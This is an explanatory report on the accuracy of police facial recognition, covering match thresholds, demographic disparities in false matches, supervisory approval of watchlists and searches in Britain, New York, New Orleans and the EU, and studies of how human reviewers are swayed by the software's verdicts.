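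Routine records cannot show how many listed people pass unnoticed, because a missed person generates no alert to review. Measuring this requires a test in which researchers know who is walking past.

### The threshold and missed people

NPL's test of the Essex software used 401 volunteers, most of them actors or extras and the rest police cadets under 18. They walked past cameras during five real deployments in London in 2022, and NPL later ran the recorded video through the software at different thresholds. At 55, the threshold Essex uses, the software detected listed people 89 per cent of the time. Only three volunteers set off a false alert at that threshold, even against the list of 180,000, and none did at 61 or above.

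Essex Police say that Paul Taylor, the police's chief scientific adviser, advised against setting the threshold below 50 without exceptional need. He also advised against setting it above 55, because more dangerous offenders would pass unnoticed. Lowering the threshold from 55 to 51 would have increased identifications by 1.7 per cent and the proportion of false alarms by 0.23 per cent. He thought this change was not necessarily worthwhile.

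Such small percentages are easy to misread. In the invented example, 1.7 per cent of 20 listed passers-by is about a third of one person. If the 0.23 per cent refers to everyone who passes, there would be 230 extra false alerts per 100,000 people. But that figure probably comes from the test list of 180,000. In that case, a list of 1,800 would produce only two or three extra false alerts for the same number of people.

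A second test produced a much lower detection rate at the same threshold. Cambridge researchers had 188 actors walk past police vans during live deployments in Chelmsford, according to Liberty Investigates' *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports that the system recognised 50.7 per cent of those on the watchlist. False alerts were extremely rare in this test too. The conditions may explain some of the gap, since NPL's volunteers walked in bright sunshine and were told not to look down at their phones. Neither result alone shows what to expect in another town.

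Failing to detect listed people also reduces precision. If the system in the invented example detected half of the 20 listed passers-by instead of 90 per cent, it would send ten correct alerts and ten false ones, and precision would be 50 per cent.

A threshold applies only to the product it was tested on. The campaign group Big Brother Watch noticed that Essex Police had justified a setting of "0.6 or above" with results for NEC's software, which the Metropolitan Police use. Essex was using Corsight's software, whose scores are on a different scale.

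### Image quality

Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2025), in *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*, found that blurred pictures mainly cause missed matches rather than false ones. They generated about 50,000 artificial faces so they could worsen one feature at a time: contrast, brightness, sharpness, the angle of the head or resolution. They then searched for 167 test faces in a database of 167 faces, which held a matching picture for about half of the test faces, and repeated this 256 times with new samples.

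False matches were most common when the pictures were close to their original quality, probably because a degraded face scores lower against everyone, including strangers, so fewer wrong pairs reach a fixed threshold. Low contrast and excessive brightness were exceptions and could produce many false matches. Misses increased as the pictures got worse, especially with blur and low resolution, and the highest miss rate was about 20 times the highest false match rate.

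This suggests that the main effect of a badly placed camera in a live system will be missed people. NPL's detection rates ranged from 84 per cent on one day in Oxford Street to 93 per cent on another at Piccadilly Circus. The effect could be worse in a retrospective search without a threshold, because a poor picture may push the right person off the list of candidates and leave only the wrong people on it.

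The experiment does not provide error rates that a police force could adopt, because Cuellar and colleagues tested one open-source system with a tiny database, and a real security camera image often has several defects at once. They write in their discussion that false matches increase with degradation, which contradicts the pattern in their results. But their point that investigators are least likely to question sharp pictures is useful in practice, since false matches were most common with those pictures.

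### Demographic differences

In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) compared 189 algorithms and found that they were 10 to 100 times more likely to misidentify black and Asian faces than white ones, according to the local news site SE Londoner. Black women had the highest rate of false matches. These results are old for a fast-changing technology, and a force needs to know how its own software performs.

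A low error rate per comparison can mislead because the system makes so many comparisons. Cuellar and colleagues quote a false-match rate of 0.0001 per cent, or one in a million, from NIST's overall figures from the same year. That is a thousandth of the rate they give for fingerprint comparison. In the invented example, checking 100,000 faces against a list of 1,000 takes 100 million comparisons, so this rate would produce 100 false alerts.

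The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) examined the older Cognitec software that British police use for retrospective searches of the Police National Database. The laboratory searched for people who were not in a test database of about 180,000 images. With the threshold at 0.8, these searches wrongly returned at least one candidate at the following rates:

| Person in the searched picture | Searches that returned a wrong candidate |
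|---|---|
| White | 0.04% |
| Asian | 4.0% |
| Black | 5.5% |
| Black men | 0.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% |

At a threshold of 0.9, the software produced no false matches for any group, but it found the right person in about 92 per cent of searches, compared with almost 100 per cent with no threshold. In a retrospective search, the people at risk from a false match are those whose photographs are in the database. According to the Home Office's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5*, the department has bought a replacement that can run without significant demographic differences, and the police have reissued guidance on manual checks. As of November 2026, the government planned to make the new software available in 2027.

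For Essex's live system, NPL found no statistically significant difference in false alerts between groups at a threshold of 55. But only three people triggered false alerts, two of them black and one Asian, which is too few to detect anything except an extreme disparity. When NPL lowered the threshold to 50, false alerts increased and the differences became significant. At that threshold, with a watchlist of 18,000, the false alert rate for the worst-affected group exceeded the national limit of 1 in 1,000. The result at 55 therefore shows that false alerts were rare, but it is much weaker evidence that they fall evenly across groups.

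Detection rates may also differ by race. At a threshold of 55, the software recognised 94 per cent of listed black men and 86 per cent of listed white men in NPL's test, a gap that could have been due to chance. In the Cambridge test, it also recognised black participants more often than others, and the difference was statistically significant. A black suspect may therefore be more likely to be caught than a white suspect on the same list, though this difference does not create false alerts. Essex paused its deployments after receiving the Cambridge results.

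The Metropolitan Police say that the imbalance among their ten false alerts comes from a very small sample and is not statistically significant. Whether it is significant depends on the ethnic make-up of the people scanned. If the software were equally likely to misidentify anyone and half the people scanned were black, at least eight of ten false alerts would involve black people about 5 per cent of the time. If only one in five were black, the chance would be less than 1 in 10,000. The software also tends to confuse people of the same sex and ethnicity, so a watchlist with many black people on it can lead to more false alerts for black passers-by. This might explain the imbalance without any fault in the software, though the effect on the people wrongly flagged would be the same.

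### The argument that modern systems rarely make mistakes

Sir Mark Rowley, the Metropolitan Police commissioner, calls live facial recognition highly accurate. In the force's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*, he says that more than three million faces passed the cameras in the previous year, "resulting in just 12 false alerts". The annual report gives ten, perhaps because it covers a different twelve months. The force also says, in *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*, that a false live alert has never led to an arrest.

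The Metropolitan Police's false-alert rate per face is more than 200 times lower than at Oxford Circus in 2020, and about 99 per cent or more of its alerts were correct. Even if the force had overlooked ten false alerts for every one it recorded, roughly nine in ten alerts would still have been correct.

High precision in London does not guarantee it elsewhere, because the Metropolitan Police concentrate deployments in crime hotspots, where many wanted people pass the cameras. Precision can be lower where hardly any do, as in the railway trial. A perfect record over a short period is also weak evidence of high precision. Sussex Police described their system as "100 percent" accurate after 61 alerts without a mistake, according to Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*. If 3 per cent of alerts were wrong, a run of 61 correct ones would still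 happen about one time in six.

Outsiders often cannot check the counts of false alerts. The Metropolitan Police reported one false alert among almost half a million faces in a pilot with fixed cameras in Croydon, but Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* notes that the force had not released the full evaluation.

A correct alert also does not always justify an arrest. According to Big Brother Watch's *The Met Police’s use of live facial recognition branded “chilling” by campaigners*, the Met's annual report shows that most people flagged were not wanted for arrest. Some are on the list so that officers can check whether they are obeying a court order. At the 2025 Notting Hill Carnival, officers using the system stopped 30 registered sex offenders and found three in breach of their conditions. If the software identified all 30 correctly, its precision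 for those stops was 100 per cent, even though 27 of the stops uncovered no breach.

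## Who approves the watchlist, the search and the action

Supervisors can catch a mistake before an alert by keeping a person off the watchlist or refusing a search or camera deployment, and after an alert by stopping officers from acting on the match. These decisions require different information. A supervisor approving a watchlist entry needs to know why the police want that person, while one approving an arrest needs to know whether the person officers have stopped is the one on the watchlist.

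The European Union restricts live facial recognition much more strictly than Britain or most American cities do. Article 5 of its AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, with three exceptions. Police may use it to search for missing people and victims of certain crimes such as trafficking, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to look for suspects in listed serious offences. A country must pass its own law before its police can use these exceptions.

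| Decision | New Orleans Police Department, draft policy | NYPD (retrospective searches only) | England and Wales (live use) | EU AI Act, Article 5 (live use) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom to look for | Police may try to locate someone only for listed reasons, such as an arrest warrant. | Detectives search existing photographs, so there is no watchlist to approve. | A senior officer approves the watchlist along with the deployment. | Police may look only for specifically targeted individuals. |
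| Whether to use the system | A lieutenant or above approves in writing. | A detective sends a request linked to a recorded case. | A superintendent or above normally authorises each deployment. | A judge or an independent authority approves each use in advance. |
| Whether to act on a match | Colleagues review the match and a supervisor approves it, but an arrest needs other evidence. | Colleagues review the match and a supervisor approves it before the detective receives it. | An operator or an officer on the ground decides. | Police may not take a decision that harms someone legally on the system's output alone. |

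Approvers differ in how close they are to the case. A lieutenant commands officers who want to solve the crime and probably wants to solve it too. A judge has no such stake and, under the AI Act, must find on objective evidence or clear indications that the use is necessary and proportionate, and must limit it to a particular time, area and set of people. But being further removed can also mean knowing less about the technology. In 2022, New Orleans criminal court judges said they did not understand it well enough to approve searches.

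### Who goes on the watchlist

Every officer who receives alerts may act on a watchlist entry, so a bad entry can cause the same mistaken stop several times. The supervisor should see the photograph and its date, the warrant or other reason for the entry, and what the requesting officer wants to happen after an alert. The supervisor can also ask whether the force would send anyone to look for this person if it had no cameras. If not, the reason for the entry is probably convenience. To approve the entry, the supervisor should sign for the reason, the permitted action and an expiry date.

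Without a second approver, an officer with access to an alert system can use it for unauthorized purposes. The New York City Department of Investigation's *DOI Examined Five Incidents and Identified One Where an NYPD Officer Violated* (2025) describes an inquiry into whether police had illegally helped with civil immigration enforcement. The investigators found that the department's policies complied with the law but that one officer had broken it. According to amNewYork, he had placed automated alerts on people whom immigration authorities were looking for. A second person required to approve each alert and the reason for it could have noticed this, if the officer had given the real reason.

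New Orleans' draft policy deals with entries less clearly than with searches. It requires the department to "work with" the city's camera control room so that entries into any system for locating people comply with the law, but this clause doesn't specify who must approve them. Another clause requires a lieutenant's written approval for every investigative use, which presumably includes entries. The same clause requires that a person's data be removed once the investigative need has ended, unless police still hold a valid warrant for a listed crime and have not found the person. It doesn't specify who must remove the data.

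Under the British arrangement, a superintendent cannot practically check every entry on a long watchlist. National guidance expects forces to load the list no more than 24 hours before a deployment, but spending 30 seconds on each of 3,000 entries would take 25 hours. The superintendent can therefore approve only the categories, such as people wanted by the courts. Somebody else has to check that each person belongs in one, and the superintendent's signature on the deployment does not confirm that this was done.

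Whoever checks the watchlist entries should also confirm that the force is still allowed to keep each photograph. HMICFRS, which inspects police forces in England and Wales, reported in November 2026 that inspectors had found custody images that forces should already have deleted (*Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight of retrospective*).

### Whether to run a search

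Under New Orleans' draft policy, a detective who wants a retrospective search must complete a form that serves as a sworn statement. The detective must name the crime that justifies the search and certify that all other reasonable means of identifying the person have failed, except in an emergency. The lieutenant can test that claim by asking, for instance, whether anyone has shown the picture to the shop's staff, and can refuse the search until somebody has.

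The draft is less clear about who must approve a search. One clause requires written approval, which can be an email, from a lieutenant or above. A second requires the detective's own supervisor to review the request and a lieutenant to verify it. A third allows approval by the immediate supervisor "and/or" a lieutenant, which would let a sergeant approve a search alone. A fourth requires case-by-case approval but ends at the word "by", before naming an approver. A detective could use the third clause to avoid seeking a lieutenant's approval, and an auditor would struggle to call that a violation.

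The NYPD Patrol Guide tells investigators to upload the picture to the department's case management system and send a request to the Facial Identification Section, which normally runs searches. Investigators without access to the system can phone or email instead, but they must give a case or complaint number. The number links the search to a recorded crime, though a supervisor still needs to judge whether that crime justifies the search.

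The supervisor should also ask whether anyone has already searched for the same face. According to the Legal Aid Society (2025), a New York public defender organization, a detective investigating public lewdness sent surveillance video to the Facial Identification Section before Trevis Williams was arrested. The section told her it had found no match. A few hours later she uploaded a possible match, which the society says came from a unit in the Intelligence Division, according to the department's records.

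Police arrested Williams in April 2025 and held him for two days. The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report* quotes him as saying that police were looking for a man 5 feet 6 inches tall, while he is 6 feet 2. Prosecutors continued with the case after his lawyers said they had evidence that he was nowhere near the scene, but it was later dismissed.

A second search can be justified, because another unit may have better software or a clearer frame from the video. But each further search could also produce a false match. If every search for someone whose photo is not in the database had a 5 per cent chance of producing a convincing wrong candidate, and the searches were independent, the chance of at least one wrong candidate in three searches would be 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 per cent. Unless supervisors reviewing a new match know about the earlier failed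 search, they have no reason to ask what has changed since then.

British forces have less consistent arrangements for retrospective searches than for live cameras. HMICFRS found that some forces had established policies and safeguards, while others relied heavily on limited national guidance. It made 16 recommendations, including clear oversight and supervision of these searches.

### What New York's inspector general found

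The inspector general for the NYPD, who is part of the city's Department of Investigation and separate from the police, examined how the NYPD's approvals worked in practice. The report came out on 17 November 2026. According to *Biometric Update*'s "NYPD facial recognition oversight gaps exposed after 26,000 searches", the report's main findings were that the NYPD "largely" complied with the city's law on disclosing surveillance technology but violated some of its own policies and failed to meet certain legal requirements.

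The Intelligence Division's records list about 33 per cent of its searches from 2024 and 2025 as having had no supervisory review. This percentage does not cover the roughly 26,000 analyses that the Facial Identification Section carried out in 2025, so it cannot be used to estimate how many of those went unapproved.

The figure is hard to interpret even for the Intelligence Division, because the inspector general acknowledged that the department's written requirements were ambiguous. Officers who thought that only possible matches needed approval, for example, might have marked a search that found nobody as unreviewed. Marking a search as reviewed also does not prove that anyone checked it carefully, since a supervisor can approve a match without opening the pictures. The figure measures how often the division recorded a review, but not how many wrong matches the reviews stopped.

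Investigators also found that authorised units had failed to document peer reviews, so nobody could tell whether those reviews had taken place. New York's policy had two human checks between the software and the detective, but an auditor could not reliably confirm either one in the Intelligence Division.

Searches of outside databases had a separate approval process. The department's logs contained 98 approved requests between October 2023 and October 2025. All came from the Intelligence and Counterterrorism Bureau, which passed them to U.S. Customs and Border Protection. The approvals did not follow the policy in force at the time. The records contained no refusals and little explanation of why the requests were approved.

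An unbroken run of approvals does not necessarily mean that the approvers were careless. If they tended to refuse 3 per cent of requests, they would still approve 98 in a row about one time in twenty. At a refusal rate of 5 per cent, the chance drops below 1 per cent. Officers may also have dropped weak requests after an informal conversation, or supervisors may have refused some without logging the refusal. The missing explanations are a more serious problem, because without explanations nobody can check whether the 98 approvals were justified.

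In the requests to the border agency, the inspector general found approvals that broke the rules and an audit trail that explained little. Mike Ricupero, who used to command the NYPD's Real Time Crime Center, gave a different account of the department's safeguards in *Police1*'s "Your agency has the technology. Can you explain how it's being used?" He said that any use of another photo database needed approval from the department's highest-ranking executive, documented in the case, and that New York used facial recognition correctly, with safeguards and audit trails. His description may be accurate for the unit he knew.

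The NYPD has three facial recognition products, which search different collections of photographs. One covers arrests in New York and New Jersey, another includes the NYPD's pictures of juveniles, and a third is limited to adults whom the NYPD has arrested. Investigators identified seven searches of juvenile photographs between November 2025 and January 2026. A request form therefore needs to state which collection the detective wants to search, so that the supervisor knows this before approving it.

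The products also contain more editing tools than the department's policy permits, including a paintbrush, and they let users export a picture and alter it elsewhere. Officials acknowledged that some former investigators had edited images extensively but said that current staff do not. A supervisor who sees only the edited face next to the candidate may be judging a resemblance that the editing created. The supervisor therefore needs to see the original too, which a 2025 city law requires the department to keep.

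The department also had no routine for reading new federal tests of its algorithms, although an update from the supplier can change how accurate an algorithm is, both overall and for different groups of people.

The inspector general made 17 recommendations, including consistent supervisory approval of possible matches and a formal, auditable process for searches through outside agencies. The NYPD said it had since brought the Intelligence Division's searches into one centre and moved the requests into a central case management system. These changes should help with the problem in the Williams case, since the inspector general had warned that separate record systems could lead to duplicate searches and conflicting results. A spokesperson told The Chief that the department was reviewing the report.

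### Whether to act on a match

In 2023, facial recognition software at a casino in Reno, Nevada, wrongly matched a customer named Jason Killinger with a man the casino had banned. A police officer responded to the suspected trespass. Killinger was carrying identity documents in his own name, which differed from the name the software had produced. A sergeant told the officer to arrest him, and the officer did.

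Given the documents, either the software had confused two people or the banned man had obtained papers in a false name. To find out which, the police needed information from outside the casino, such as the state's licensing records or a fingerprint check. The sergeant's instruction gave the officer the authority of a higher rank but no new evidence that the customer was the banned man.

A short calculation shows how much an approval is worth. Suppose nine in ten matches of this kind are right, so the odds that the officer has the listed person are 9 to 1. An approval changes those odds by this factor:

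odds after approval = odds before × (chance of approval if the match is right ÷ chance of approval if it is wrong)

A sergeant who hears only "the system says it's him" will approve correct and incorrect matches about equally often. If the odds that a match is correct were 9 to 1 before the review, they are still about 9 to 1 after approval. If the sergeant has someone check the man's licence first, and as a result approves 95 per cent of correct matches but only 20 per cent of wrong ones, approval multiplies the odds by 95/20, or 4.75. The odds rise to about 43 to 1, so about 98 per cent of approved matches are correct. These percentages are invented, but the same calculation works for any approver. For a supervisor who never refuses a request, the multiplier is 1, so approval does not make a request any more likely to be a good one.

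In the Reno case, the claims about the officer's conduct in Killinger's complaint are allegations. A detective has testified that she was told not to write a report. Her sworn testimony is stronger evidence than a complaint, but other witnesses can contradict it, and it is not a court finding that the instruction was given or was improper. If her account is right, the instruction was a separate failure from the sergeant's. A missing report makes it harder to find out later what the sergeant knew when he approved the arrest.

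A supervisor deciding on an arrest should see both pictures, the watchlist entry or warrant, and any evidence against the match, such as a different name, height or date of birth. Officers asking for approval tend to give the reasons in favour first, so the supervisor has to ask what does not fit. Ricupero's questions for detectives are a good start: where was the person at the time of the crime, did he live in New York, and was he in prison, in hospital or in another country? Each answer comes from a source other than the match. The signed approval should name that source, so that a court or an auditor has more to examine than the word "approved".

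Under New Orleans' draft policy, if reviewers disagree about a possible facial recognition match, the supervisor directs staff to keep looking for one. The detective receives a negative result only if no candidate emerges or the supervisor withholds approval. This pushes the unit towards finding somebody. Under a neutral rule, a disagreement could end the search, and the unit would tell the detective that the reviewers could not agree.

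The same supervisor may also be too involved to judge the result. The draft makes whoever reviews a request responsible for running it through the databases, reviewing the response and making sure the file is complete. A supervisor who has already decided a search was worthwhile may be slow to conclude that it produced nothing.

### Matches from other agencies

Approval rules often apply to searches that a force runs on its own system, and officers can avoid them, deliberately or not, by asking someone else to search. In New York, an NYPD investigator asked a fire department official to look for a pro-Palestinian demonstrator with Clearview AI, a commercial service that searches photographs collected from the internet. A judge found that this search "clearly contravene[d] official NYPD policy". The Legal Aid Society alleged more broadly that police were using outside agencies to get round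 their restrictions, and this allegation prompted the inspector general's investigation.

The requests to the border agency show how little a police force may know about a search that another agency runs for it. The inspector general's report does not identify which databases the agency searched. The agency uses Clearview in some of its intelligence work, but the report does not establish that it did so for any of the 98 requests. A supervisor who does not know what photographs the other agency holds cannot assess whether the search is lawful or how likely it is to return the wrong person.

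Milwaukee police had no facial recognition system of their own and used other agencies' systems. At a public meeting on 5 February 2026, a member of the city's Fire and Police Commission, which oversees the department, asked whether officers were still doing this. Inspector Paul Lough replied that they were using it "as needed". Another commissioner, Bree Spencer, said she had not known that the searches were continuing. *How public concern stopped facial recognition technology in Milwaukee* (Morales and Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the department had no internal procedures for them.

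The next day the department announced that it was banning all use of facial recognition by its officers and would not buy a system. According to Gutierrez (2026), in *Tech policy expert weighs in on Milwaukee facial recognition tech debate*, the ban will last at least until the department has agreed a formal policy with the city council and the mayor's office. Katie Kinsey of the Policing Project at New York University, who spoke at the meeting, told Gutierrez that police have kept too few records of cases and outcomes for anyone to weigh the technology's benefits against its drawbacks. Borrowing a system makes this worse, because the lender may hold the only log and has no reason to record whether the borrower made an arrest.

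The US Congress's audit office, the GAO, advised 13 federal agencies to track which outside facial recognition systems their employees used and to assess the risks (GAO, 2021). One was the Internal Revenue Service, the tax authority, whose criminal investigators had used such systems between 2018 and 2020 without any means of tracking them. From December 2022, a named director had to approve each use and keep the authorisation for auditors (*Biometric Update*, "IRS buys Clearview access in facial recognition reversal").

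In 2024 the tax authority told the auditors that its investigators had stopped using outside systems and did not plan to resume. The auditors closed their recommendation to assess the risks, apparently for that reason. In March 2026 the investigators bought a $63,000 subscription to Clearview. Even if the director has approved every search since then, those approvals don't replace a decision on whether the system is accurate and lawful enough to use at all. A force needs to make that decision again whenever it gains access to a new source of matches.

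New Orleans' draft policy would cover most borrowed searches. One clause would require officers to log every request and use, including those made through the state's fusion centre, the city's camera control room or "any outside entity", with the name of the supervisor who approved it. Another would limit access to the department's own trained investigators and to organisations with a written agreement, which Project NOLA did not have. Neither clause plainly covers a match that arrives without a request. A rule can close that gap by requiring a supervisor's approval before an officer acts on any facial recognition result, including one the officer did not request.

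### Urgent cases and the time approval takes

Supervisors can make most of the decisions about an alert before it arrives. They can approve the watchlist entry days earlier and attach an instruction, such as "arrest on warrant once identity is confirmed" or "speak to, do not detain". When the alert arrives, officers only have to decide whether the person on camera is the person on the watchlist. Police officers object that approval takes too long when a wanted person is walking past a camera. This is a fair objection to New Orleans' procedure for retrospective searches, which involves a form, a lieutenant and peer review, but it is a weaker objection to approval in general.

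Review by a sergeant at the deployment takes time, but officers can keep the passer-by in sight while the sergeant looks at the two pictures on the operator's screen. At a normal walking pace, a person covers about 170 metres in two minutes. If the person gets away, the police lose one opportunity to find someone they may well find again. That loss is small for most watchlist entries but serious for a few.

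Whether a supervisor can review every alert also depends on how many there are. In Essex in 2026, roughly one face in 2,000 set off an alert. If 3,000 people passed the cameras each hour, a sergeant would have an alert to consider about every 40 minutes. Hundreds of alerts a day would overwhelm a single supervisor, but officers could not check that many properly either, and the remedy is a shorter watchlist or a higher match threshold. For retrospective searches, New York's 26,000 analyses a year come to about 71 a day. At five minutes each, approving all of them would take about six hours, less than one supervisor's shift.

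Some cases are too urgent for even a sergeant's quick check, such as when police believe a listed man is on his way to attack someone. Under the EU's AI Act, police may start without authorisation in a justified emergency but must apply for it within 24 hours. If the judge or authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete all the data and results. In England and Wales, an inspector can authorise an urgent live deployment in place of a superintendent. The superintendent must be told as soon as practicable and can then end it.

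New Orleans' draft is less strict. Officers searching for a missing person in imminent danger do not need a lieutenant's approval. To prevent a crime that would cause serious injury or death, officers may track someone by clothing, vehicle or similar features, and they need a supervisor's approval only "when feasible". They must document and log every use, but the draft does not require anyone to check afterwards whether the emergency was real. The log has a space for the approving supervisor's name, which would presumably be left blank if no supervisor approved the use.

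An officer who acts without approval in an emergency should write down before the end of the shift what the danger was, what the alert showed and why no supervisor could be reached. A supervisor who took no part should then decide within a fixed time whether the exception was justified, and the EU's 24 hours is a workable limit. That supervisor should read the officer's reasons before learning how the stop ended, because an arrest of the right person can make a weak claim of emergency look convincing. If the supervisor finds that there was no emergency, the force should remove the entry or the search results, unless it must keep them as evidence for a complaint or a court case.

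The force should also count how often officers use the exception. If they use it for one alert in fifty, the ordinary procedure is probably fast enough. If they use it for half of all alerts, either the procedure is too slow for live work or officers are using the exception to avoid it. A senior officer can find out which by reading the reasons officers gave.

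## Checking the match independently

A supervisor who approves a stop usually relies on an operator's judgement that two pictures show the same person. To check that judgement, someone else has to compare the faces. Reviewers catch most of the software's mistakes when the pictures are good, but they also reject some correct matches, and they do worse when they know which answer to expect.

### Comparing two faces feature by feature

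People normally recognise a face as a whole. This works well for friends and relatives but badly for strangers, because the viewer has not learned how their faces change with the light, the camera or a new haircut. Trained examiners therefore set the overall impression aside and compare one feature at a time. The New Orleans Police Department's draft policy lists the eyes, ears, nose, mouth, chin, lips, eyebrows and hairline, along with scars, marks and tattoos.

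A careful reviewer starts with the camera picture alone and decides whether it is good enough to use. He notes each feature he can make out, such as an attached earlobe or a mole under the left eye, before he looks at the watchlist photograph, because seeing the clear photograph first might lead him to "find" its features in the blurred one. He then asks whether lighting, angle, expression or the time between the pictures could explain each difference. Hair and weight can change within weeks, but the shape of an adult's ear changes little. An unexplained difference is a reason to reject the match, even if many other features agree, because unrelated people often have similar noses or hairlines.

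A wrongful arrest in Detroit shows how little a list of similarities can prove. *Peepers & Pixels* (Merino, Pangelinan and colleagues, 2025) describes how a state police analyst searched about 49 million photographs for a man filmed stealing. Two algorithms each returned 243 candidates, and an expired driving licence photograph of Robert Williams came ninth on one list. The analyst noted that the camera picture was poor but still identified several features consistent with Williams. Williams' current licence photograph was also in the database but appeared on neither list. Its absence should have counted against the match, but a second reviewer who received only the selected pair could not have known about it.

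### Why the software's mistakes also fool people

In the invented example of 100,000 passers-by, the software makes 100 million comparisons and sends ten false alerts. Those ten pairs are among the most alike it found, so the reviewer has to tell lookalikes apart, which is much harder than telling apart two random strangers. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) found that people choosing from a candidate list produced by face recognition software were wrong on over half of trials with adult faces.

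Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, measured how many of these lookalikes people catch. They ran four commercial algorithms of similar accuracy on passport-style photographs of about 2,000 people. For each algorithm and each of three security settings, they selected the three most similar pairs of different people that the algorithm would wrongly match, excluding twins. The lowest setting covered false-match rates between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, and the highest between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million.

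The 801 volunteers had no training in face comparison. Each judged nine pairs of different people and three pairs of the same person, without seeing the algorithm's result and without a time limit. They wrongly accepted 8.5 per cent of the lookalikes at the lowest setting and 21 per cent at the highest. The error rate more than doubled, while detection fell from about 92 per cent to 79 per cent. The paper's discussion wrongly describes detection as dropping by more than half.

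Tightening the false-match rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 produces a hundred times fewer false matches, while the reviewers' error rate rises about two and a half times. On those figures, the tighter threshold would still let roughly forty times fewer mistakes get past both the software and the reviewer. But a force cannot assume that its reviewers will catch the same share of false matches after it tightens the threshold.

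The choice of software may matter too. Judging from the published results, volunteers at the highest setting accepted about 16 per cent of the lookalikes from one algorithm and 29 per cent of those from another. Each algorithm supplied only three pairs at each setting, so one unusually deceptive pair could explain much of this gap. Even so, a force buying software could test how well its own reviewers catch each product's mistakes.

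The volunteers also accepted only 67 per cent of the pairs that did show the same person. The researchers counted "not sure" as a rejection. They had picked the least similar true matches that the software would still accept at its strictest setting, so most real matches should be easier.

Live systems may show reviewers harder lookalikes than those tested. The invented example assumes a false-match rate of 1 in 10 million, and the rate for Essex's software was roughly 1 in 100 million. Edakoth and colleagues expect reviewers to do worse beyond the range they tested, but their collection of photographs was too small to test this.

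### When the picture is too poor to check

Street cameras rarely produce passport-quality pictures. Merino and colleagues tested how much detail people need to match faces, measuring resolution as the number of pixels between the pupils. They showed 100 untrained students and university employees 320 pairs of police photographs. Each pair had one clear image and one reduced to between 30 and 5 pixels, and in half the pairs both images showed the same man. The researchers chose pairs that were difficult for software and allowed 15 seconds for each.

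| Pixels between the pupils | Pairs people judged correctly | Different-person pairs people judged correctly | People's certainty score | Pairs software judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 66.2% | 68.2% | 79.3% | 96.9% |
| 20 | 63.5% | 63.5% | 78.5% | 98.4% |
| 15 | 58.3% | 62.5% | 78.0% | 100% |
| 10 | 50.7% | 57.4% | 77.0% | 95.3% |
| 5 | 35.9% | 42.7% | 70.7% | 26.6% |

A definite answer scores 100 per cent for certainty, "probably" scores 50 and "unsure" scores zero. Accuracy at 5 pixels was below 50 per cent, probably because "unsure" earned no credit. At 10 pixels, people recognised only 44 per cent of the true matches, so a reviewer with the same accuracy would discard more than half of a system's correct alerts.

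Certainty hardly changed as resolution fell from 30 to 10 pixels, although accuracy fell to chance level. A reviewer's confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether a picture is usable, and a force should set a minimum resolution in advance. Merino and colleagues cite an earlier study in which even trained reviewers' accuracy fell from at least 94 per cent on the best images to about 50 per cent on the worst.

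### How the software's verdict influences the reviewer

Unlike the volunteers in both experiments, an operator looking at an alert knows what the software has decided, and may accept the match for that reason. Psychologists call this tendency automation bias.

Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, found that an earlier verdict shifted people's own judgements by a similar amount whether they thought it came from a computer or another person. A colleague's opinion can therefore bias a reviewer too. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, found that the effect was stronger when masks hid part of the face.

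Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) measured how time pressure affects reliance on automated face matching in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*. They showed 129 people pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. Participants judged whether the faces matched, saw a simulated recognition system's answer and then judged again. They knew the system was right 92.3 per cent of the time.

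Seeing the system's verdict raised participants' accuracy from 65.3 to 78.9 per cent, still well below what the system achieved alone. When the system was wrong, their accuracy fell by 31 to 45 per cent of its starting level. Participants who had been guessing switched to the wrong verdict in a third of cases, compared with one in fifteen for those who had been certain. The faces disappeared before the verdict came up, so participants could not look again. Each participant saw only six wrong verdicts.

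The people in this experiment did better overall mainly by agreeing with a system that was usually right. Police reviewers have to find the cases where the software is wrong, so the overall improvement is not a good reason to show them the verdict.

Claims about accuracy can strengthen the effect. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, gave 94 people verdicts from the same software but told them that its accuracy was 95 per cent, 70 per cent or unknown. People who believed the 95 per cent figure followed wrong verdicts more often than those who had heard 70 per cent. A force that tells its operators the system is highly accurate may make them less likely to notice its mistakes.

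Background information can distort a face comparison more than a confidence score does. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) asked 149 people to compare a picture of a suspect with three lookalikes, none of whom was the suspect. In one task, the researchers randomly assigned the lookalikes confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. Participants rated the face with the highest score as the most similar, but they picked all three about equally often. In another task, the researchers randomly assigned life histories, and participants most often picked the man who supposedly had convictions for similar crimes.

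Nearly three-quarters of the participants in the first task picked somebody, although the right answer was "none of them". Most also failed an attention check, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain. Still, the result is a good reason to hide the watchlist entry from whoever compares the faces, though the officer who acts on the match needs to read it.

One possible remedy is to have people decide before they see the software's verdict. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, tested this with 86 people and software that was right 92.5 per cent of the time. In one condition, participants saw the verdict beside the faces. In another, they answered first, saw the verdict only if it contradicted them, and could then change their answer.

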